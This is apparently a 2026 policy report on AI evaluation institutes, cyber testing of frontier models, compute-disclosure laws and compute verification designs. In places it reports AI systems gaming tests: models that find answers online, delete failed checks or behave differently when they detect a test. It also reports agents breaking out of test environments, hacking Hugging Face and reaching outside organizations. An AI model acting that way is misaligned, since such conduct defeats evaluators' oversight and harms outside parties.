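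Five months later, at a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's press release of December 9, 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It presents public trust as necessary for countries if people are to adopt AI. The word "safety" appears only in the Network's old name, and the release does not mention risks, although the 2024 mission statement had put research on risks and capabilities first.

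The ten members stayed, and the UK became Network Coordinator, which helps shape the group's work on measurement. The press release mentions no budget or staff for the coordinator and no authority over the other members.

Outside observers interpreted the change differently. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* placed it in a wider trend. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes a move away from "a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks" and toward rigorous, comparable evaluation of both capabilities and risks. That account implies that the Network's subject became broader, but its first guidance covers a fairly small part of evaluation.

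### The Network's first best-practice document

The members completed this guidance around their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, held alongside a machine-learning conference. Company leaders and civil society groups also attended. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members showed each other their testing tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents.

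The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for third-party evaluators, meaning organizations that test models they did not build. It covers existing tests that software can grade, often with another AI model as the judge. Much of it builds on a NIST draft, so American standards work still has considerable influence on the Network's methods.

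An evaluator should first write down why the test is needed and what it should measure. "Reasoning" is too vague, but "ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is specific enough to check. The next step is to find a benchmark that measures this. A benchmark is of little use for comparing frontier models if they all already score near the top, as was probably true of at least two of the three benchmarks in the Network's first joint exercise. Scores also mislead if the questions were in a model's training data, which is a reason to keep some questions private.

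The advice on comparing results addresses another problem from that exercise, which was that the institutes used different prompts. NAAIMES separates how a model produces answers from how evaluators grade them. It advises that grading always be the same, but allows prompts and settings to differ between models if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back.

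Refining a prompt creates a further difficulty. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score will probably overstate the model's ability, because some of the gain comes from luck with those particular questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- **Exploratory set:** a handful of questions, perhaps two to five, for a first look at how the model behaves.
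- **Tuning set:** typically 70% to 80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** typically 20% to 30%, which the evaluator leaves alone until the end and uses only for the reported score.

This makes the final score less precise. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and an evaluator uses 4 to explore, 296 to tune and 100 for the final score. If the model gets 70% of the last 100 right, the margin of error is:

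1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points either way

With all 400 questions it would be about 4.5 points. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb, since the number of questions in each set matters more than the share. It also tells evaluators to report the uncertainty and run each question several times. Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's answers, but they cannot make up for a small number of questions.

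Evaluators should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the company serving it, the exact code and every setting. They should start with small runs and read transcripts, especially of failures. Some models score well by cheating, for example by finding the answers online or deleting a check they had failed. Others behave differently when they detect signs of a test, and a model may detect them without its output showing it. NAAIMES has no solution to this and asks evaluators to report any case where the output does show it.

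The recommendations are sensible, and following them would have prevented some of the trouble in the joint exercises. But the document does not explain how to interpret results, and it leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how models tend to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. Governments worried about security need these tests most. Members plan to address agents next.

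Three institutes published companion posts. Singapore's discusses testing a whole product instead of the model inside it. France's advises evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform, and whether any result would change it. Canada's argues for being as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding dangerous material, such as working jailbreaks or data on biological weapons.

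Canada's approach would also suit compute figures. Governments could publish their counting methods and keep the details of individual training runs confidential. But the Network has no guide to counting training compute, and NAAIMES discusses computing only in connection with running tests.

### Japan, South Korea and Germany

Some institutes now cooperate in pairs. On October 8 and 9, 2026, the Japanese and South Korean institutes, which have both kept "safety" in their names, held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026), on a Japanese news site, reports on the workshop.

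The Korean side presented its policy research, its evaluations of models, and its work on attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text. The Japanese side described trials in health care and robotics. It also described its project to build benchmarks for Japanese-language AI, which covers eight subjects, including bias, disinformation, leaks and agents. Both sides discussed testing across languages and cultures.

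The institutes wanted to prepare for regular information sharing, but they signed no agreement and announced no joint project. The workshop probably helped their specialists learn about each other's methods. The published program did not cover compute or training runs.

Germany had belonged to the Network only through the EU. In June 2026 its National Security Council decided to create a national institute, DE-AISI, to analyze the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. Wählisch reports that the subject had gained wider attention when Germans debated whether criminals could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host the institute.

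Germans disagree about its scope. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants a research body with no regulatory role that deals only with serious threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it also to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in workplaces, health care and policing.

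The government has also not decided what happens when DE-AISI finds a serious danger. Wählisch asks which authority could then order a company to act, when the institute would have to bring in the federal cybersecurity office, the Federal Network Agency or the EU AI Office, and when the public should be told. A fixed procedure would matter more than the choice of city. If DE-AISI had to pass serious findings to a body that can demand changes, Germany could avoid a weakness of the British model without making the institute a regulator. The European Commission already has this power over general-purpose models.

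### What companies let the institutes test

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents under evaluation acted against real people on the internet in July 2026. It tightened its control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most of its testing around the start of October.

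In November, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it, using Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy had no weak route that its builders knew of, whereas each of UK AISI's earlier networks had contained one for models to find.

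The institute also tested two older OpenAI models on the same network. All three worked without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence, though a model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. The cost estimates cover running the models and exclude training.

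The conditions favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. Turning them off was the right choice for measuring capability, but outside testers need the company's permission to do so because they can't do it with an ordinary account.

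UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI released the model about a week later and rated its cyber capability "Critical" under its own safety rules. UK AISI published its results only after the release, on December 1, and agreed that they supported the rating.

This access also varies by company. In September, Anthropic reportedly released a major model without giving it to UK AISI first. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute says it expects to test frontier models from other developers, but those companies will have to agree.

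Tests of this kind also go out of date quickly. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". If an institute needs five months to build a test and models pass it the first time, it has to keep building harder tests for its testing to stay informative.

Much less is public about CAISI's access. The center's evaluations still rest on voluntary agreements, like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic signed with its predecessor in 2024. On August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies accepted a new voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, which officials had developed after Trump's June order. The administration does not plan to publish the framework. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), even the models it covers and the thresholds it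 uses are secret, and smaller AI companies are unhappy about this.

CAISI can therefore test models that companies choose to give it. It is not public whether companies must supply versions without safeguards, whether CAISI may share its findings with UK AISI, or whether anyone in the government learns how much compute a model took to train. CAISI may not be the main reviewer, because the June order gave the director of the National Security Agency the leading role in judging cyber capabilities.

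J-AISI also relies on agreements, and signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026, according to 春夏冬. It has begun to measure cyber capabilities itself by testing how well models develop attack code. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 points out of 16, and the downloadable Chinese model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the accord's title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

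Each company promised to take four steps, which 央广网 describes:

1. Set up controls and monitoring to stop models from breaking into computer systems or using them in unintended ways.
2. Create an internal team to keep these controls working and fix problems.
3. Bring in an independent outside body to assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board make sure that the company fixes every problem found.

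The companies are also to watch for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to work on standards.

The accord's four steps do not include giving a model to CAISI or any other institute for testing. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work, while an institute measures what a model can do. The auditor's findings go to the committee of the company's own board, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

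Unlike Biden's order, none of the four steps requires a company to tell the government about its chips, training compute or planned training runs. Under the accord, an auditor might see some training records while checking a company's controls, but the government would have no right to them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties, though its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

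It also had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. They are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by then. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it had assessed any of its controls.

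### Arguments over the security focus

The narrower focus probably helped the institutes survive. The American institute continued after Biden's order ended, with a mission that suited the new administration. UK AISI's work is useful to other parts of the British government. The NCSC helped review Zero Energy and, after seeing the results, told organizations to reassess their defenses. Germany's National Security Council made the decision to create an institute there. An institute that studied every social effect of AI might have found it harder to win that kind of support, and the smaller institutes could not have studied so many subjects anyway.

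A shared interest in measurement may also have kept the Network together. Governments that disagree about regulation, or about whether "safety" is a useful word, can still agree that a test should have complete logs and a separate set of questions for the final score. The United States remained a member after changing its institute's mission.

With this change, the Network's members lost a shared purpose. Bias, privacy and the use of AI in hiring or policing affect far more people today than attacks by AI agents on company networks, but the British government told its institute not to work on bias. Individual members can still take up such subjects, as Japan has with its benchmarks for bias and disinformation. But the Network no longer presents itself as a group of safety institutes, and in its announcements it writes more about trust and adoption than about preventing harm.

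Independence is the more serious concern. Wählisch accepts that elected governments should decide which risks matter most, but argues that scientific findings should not depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge. He recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results. CAISI's protections of this kind are weak at best. A new administration rewrote its mission within five months of taking office, and by late 2026 CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing at least some of its research. Security work also gives officials reasons for secrecy, some of which will be good.

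UK AISI shows that a security institute can still be fairly open. It disclosed its own failure in July and published the Zero Energy results, including the setup error, 18 days after testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Its dependence on companies is a problem, but one that predates its change of name. The comparison with CAISI suggests that an institute's freedom to publish matters more than whether its mandate refers to safety or security.

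A security mandate could lead governments to collect more data on compute but share less of it. A government that sees frontier AI as a matter of national security has a stronger reason to find out who is training what, and on how many chips. It also has a stronger reason to classify that information, and if it does, the other members of the Network will probably never see it.

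## Laws that make developers disclose training compute, 2025 to 2026

After Executive Order 14110 ended in January 2025, no American developer had to tell the federal government about its training runs. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and South Korea now use training compute to determine which developers must give information to a government or the public. Only the EU's law expressly requires developers to report how much compute they used. The other three use compute to identify the developers that must explain how they manage risk.

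### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company offers on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they reserve computing capacity in advance. A company that has booked the example cluster of 20,000 chips for 90 days knows from the start that it will pass 10^25, so its notice could be due early in the run. None of the other three laws gives a government such early warning.

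In the notice, the developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

Developers must record the compute figure in technical documentation, which they must keep up to date and give to the EU AI Office on request. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to cover the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed, along with the model's design and training data. BIS wanted much of the same training-run data from American developers, but it would have received notices every quarter, while the Commission has to ask. Developers of open models do not have to keep this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

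The preamble counts the compute used for pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. BIS's proposed definitions did not mention synthetic data, which includes text that an older model wrote for the new one. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers estimate compute from either the model's design or the hardware's use, and allow an error of 30%. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

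If another company modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute, the guidelines treat that company as a provider with its own duties. For the 90-day run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes by the developer. The 90-day run, at 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, falls below this threshold. If the developer then used 4 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.02 × 10^26 and the law would apply. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could probably leave out the compute used to generate it.

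Developers have to disclose three kinds of information:

- **A public report when they release a frontier model.** It gives the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- **A confidential summary of risks from using frontier models inside the company.** Only the large developers owe this. They send it to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
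- **Reports of critical safety incidents.** These also go to the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

None of these documents has to contain a compute figure. A published report doesn't by itself show that a model passed 10^26 operations, because companies publish similar documents for smaller models too. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and they can redact trade secrets from anything they publish under the law.

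*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The public bodies have no claims about compute to check.

SB 53's incident reporting requirement is also narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not apply, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the statute's definition of a critical incident requires death, injury, or harm from a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens during a test designed to bring out that behavior. In August, OpenAI asked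 California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### New York and South Korea

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to align most of its definitions with California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will have 72 hours to report, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

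South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The decree also requires that the system use the most advanced technology and be able to seriously affect people's safety or basic rights. The developer of such a system must assess and reduce risks throughout its life, monitor safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. These filings concern safety measures, and the Act itself does not require developers to report a compute figure.

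| Law | Threshold | Does later fine-tuning count? | Recipient | Public or confidential | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Yes, and synthetic data | European Commission | Confidential, except for a list of models with systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Yes | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Release reports public; incident and internal-use reports confidential | $1 million per violation |
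| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Yes, as in California | The public; Department of Financial Services | Safety frameworks public; incident reports confidential | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more | Yes, the total is cumulative | Minister of Science and ICT | No duty to publish | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring a corrective order |

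All four laws rely on what developers themselves report. CSIS notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would also have placed duties on companies that supply compute. Those companies could have given the state a second source of information.

### Status in December 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review, and the Korean Act followed three weeks later. South Korea's government has promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York.

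A federal law could still override the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Congress was still discussing draft legislation in October 2026.

California has continued as if its law will survive. On November 18, the state recommended independent testing at every stage of training, wider incident reporting and an emergency power to shut down dangerous models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Testing during training would require someone outside the company to know that a run was under way, and SB 53 does not provide for that.

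### Passing the filings to a foreign institute

The EU's filings would interest a foreign institute most, because they can include compute figures. The EU AI Office handles them and also belongs to the Network, but it cannot simply pass them to the other members. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that it obtains under the Act. It allows the Commission to exchange such information with a country outside the EU only if:

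- the exchange is necessary and follows the relevant international and trade agreements;
- the recipient is a regulatory authority;
- the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

UK AISI, CAISI and J-AISI have no regulatory powers, so they would probably not qualify however well they protected the data. The Commission could perhaps tell BIS, which regulates American exports, about a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if the EU and the United States had a suitable arrangement. But BIS would need its own authority to pass the information to CAISI, and the arrangement might forbid it from doing so.

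Foreign institutes can get some information more easily. The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, though the list need not include the models' training compute. A developer can also send its documentation directly to a foreign institute, because Article 78 binds the authorities and does not stop a company from sharing its own secrets. The most practical option for UK AISI may therefore be to ask developers for a copy of what they gave the Commission.

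California's law lets officials send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list includes no foreign body. CAISI, a federal body, could receive an incident report and perhaps pass it to a foreign institute. The permission does not cover summaries of risks from internal use, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to those summaries to staff who need to see them.

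New York's amended act follows California's model and likewise creates no channel for sharing information with institutes abroad. South Korea's Act makes international cooperation one of its safety institute's tasks, but does not expressly permit the institute to send developers' filings to foreign partners. Even if both governments found a way to share the filings, the documents would mostly describe precautions and incidents.

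### The Commission's powers and first inquiries

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and require a provider to fix, restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

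The Commission can also fine a company for supplying false or incomplete information, which gives developers a reason to report compute honestly. But the Act's powers over general-purpose models do not include inspecting data centers. Officials could check whether the reported compute, training time and energy use are consistent, but a consistent set of false numbers would pass that check, as it would have under BIS's proposed rule.

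In October 2026, the Commission sent its first requests for information. They went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. Virkkunen did not mention training compute.

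The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents in the summer. Hugging Face was hacked, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a report by the broadcaster Euronews. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU. Formal investigations could open in December or January, though the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

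The Act may not apply to these incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that both incidents fall under this exclusion because they happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

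The text of the Act gives some support to each side. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did end up in real systems, but the companies had not planned a real-world test. Article 55 gives the Commission more support because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That requirement would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's case is probably stronger if the tested model was already on sale, and weaker if it was a research model the company never meant to release.

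A broad exclusion would also delay the reporting of compute data. The duty to notify assumes that a developer can report a run before training ends, when the model is not yet on the market. If all work before release were exempt, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report until then. It might never have to report a model it kept for its own research, however much compute it had used.

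### Why compute has become a weaker sign of capability

The amount of compute behind a model is a good guide to its abilities only if training methods stay the same. With better algorithms and data, a developer can reach the same level with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues combined results from many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, which let them compare models that had taken different tests. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year:

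compute needed after t years ≈ compute needed today ÷ 6^t

For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, this gives:

after one year: 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

after two years: 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The 20,000-chip cluster would need 145 days to train the model today. In one year it would need 24 days, and in two years 4 days. Training the model over 90 days would take about 32,000 chips today but only about 900 in two years. The chips' power use would drop from 45 megawatts to about 1.3, and a site that small would be far easier to hide.

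Scher and colleagues assumed when they drafted their treaty that the compute needed would fall threefold each year. Under the sixfold estimate, the amount needed after two years is a quarter of what their assumption implies.

The estimate may not hold equally for training runs of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In Davidson's example, with invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A rate measured on the largest models could therefore overstate what someone with a small cluster can do. This makes the two-year figure less certain than the one-year figure.

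On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He also wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training.

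SB 53 also counts those stages, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models appear to fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above 10^26, which is possible because "most" does not mean all. However, SB 53 requires release reports and incident reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release a leading model without having to provide either report, though it might choose to.

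Lawmakers probably did not expect this. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), when SB 53 passed in autumn 2025, analysts thought that a few models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI had exceeded 10^26 operations and that other major developers' models soon would. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models may still be above the EU's threshold, but Kaplan's statement does not establish that.

### Lower thresholds and other triggers

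One remedy is to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026. California would then need a threshold close to the EU's to cover models of the same ability, and would have to lower it again every year.

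The Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and South Korea can change its decree, but California's legislature would have to amend the statute. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed a power to adjust the bill's definitions as part of narrowing it to meet objections. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the state's technology department will report annually from 2027 on whether the thresholds need updating. The department can only advise.

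A lower threshold also covers more companies. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, because it would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This is a fair objection to heavy duties, since chips get cheaper and more startups will be able to afford such runs, but it is much weaker against a one-page notice. SB 53 already requires less of developers with revenue under $500 million.

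Lawmakers could instead base developers' duties on what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek, whose models fell below SB 53's compute threshold in 2025, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. Testing would identify such a model regardless of its training compute.

Developers disagree about what to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and that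 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between them are rough. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could make models harder to align.

Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. Together, these measures would show far more about a model's dangers than a FLOP count does. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a capability threshold cannot give a regulator notice of a planned run. The results also depend on the tester's effort, as the institutes found when they used different prompts in the Network's first joint exercise.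 A developer could therefore stay below a threshold by testing its model badly.

A bill introduced in California on December 8, 2026, would apply to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and had trained at least one model using more than 10^25 FLOP. It would also cap the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier AI research and development. To enforce that cap, the state would need reports on how a company divides all its compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026).

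Spending does not shrink when algorithms improve, and auditors already check large companies' accounts. But a size test based on spending would exempt a small company that reached the frontier cheaply. It also does not identify which model to examine, so it works better for deciding who must report than what they must report.

A compute threshold is probably best used as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, and outsiders have some chance of checking the figure against chips and electricity use. A regulator could require a short notice above a fairly low threshold and reserve expensive duties for models that do badly in tests. The AI Act already works somewhat like this, because developers can contest the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate smaller models. Kaplan also takes compute seriously, calling it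 "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The filter is less useful for an international limit. backslashN argues that Kaplan's figures are bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, and that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If Nesov is right, a threshold can still identify many of the most powerful new models, but it would not stop others from reaching the same level a year or two later on clusters too small to report. That would make it inadequate for a treaty meant to keep a dangerous ability from spreading, though an institute could still use it to choose which model to test next.

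## Designs for verifying compute use without exposing secrets, 2025

The disclosure laws of 2025 and 2026 depend on developers' own figures, and none gives a regulator a way to detect false figures that are consistent with one another. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, set out ways to check such claims even when a government is helping to falsify them. They drew on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security, chip hardware and AI policy.

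The designs cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips working for several months. They leave open which rules governments should adopt and who should inspect. A rule might limit training compute, or require tests for biological weapons risks before a company releases a model widely. In either case, inspectors must learn which models, data and code a developer used before they can judge whether it followed the rule.

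### The two goals

Owners first declare their large clusters and what they ran on them. Inspectors then have to show that the declared uses are as described and follow the rules, and that no large use is undeclared. Each of these two goals has two parts, to cover the four ways to cheat. Baker and colleagues adapted the goals from the IAEA's separate checks on declared and undeclared nuclear material.

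| Goal | Way to cheat | What inspectors have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are as described and follow the rules | Describe a workload falsely | The chips really ran that workload |
| | Describe forbidden work truthfully and hope nobody notices | The model, data and code pass the agreed tests |
| No large use is undeclared | Do secret work on a declared cluster | Declared workloads explain nearly all of the cluster's computing |
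| | Use a hidden cluster | No large group of chips is missing from the declarations |

A cheat will normally choose the method that inspectors are least likely to catch, so the scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check. A cheat could also combine methods, doing half of a forbidden run on a declared cluster and half on a hidden one. Inspectors could allow for this by setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

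Some rules need fewer checks. A treaty that only capped the number of chips each country could own would require inspectors to look for hidden clusters, but not to find out what the chips were doing. Inspectors could skip the search for hidden clusters if a company only had to prove that it was serving customers with the model it advertised.

Scher and Thiergart organize their earlier report around three policy goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that model evaluations are authentic. They chose these goals to illustrate the available methods, and say that a real agreement might need more ambitious ones. They also emphasize that giving inspectors access can make up for immature technology. For example, inspectors could read the code running on a cluster, which would require no new devices but would expose the owner's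 secrets. Baker and colleagues concentrate on methods that would keep those secrets from the inspectors.

### Evidence from chips, cables and power meters

Baker and colleagues group their methods into six layers, three that use technical devices and three that rely on people. Each layer could in principle support both goals by itself.

The most direct evidence would come from security features in the AI chips. With secure boot, a chip starts only with an approved version of its system software. Inspectors could require software that signs a certificate for every workload, confirming, for example, that a certain model came from certain code and data. The chip could also keep a secure count of its certificates, so the owner could not delete one undetected. Some chips might not work without a current license, which would make a hidden cluster useless. Shavit's 2023 scheme for logging slices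 of a model's weights also relied on the chips' software.

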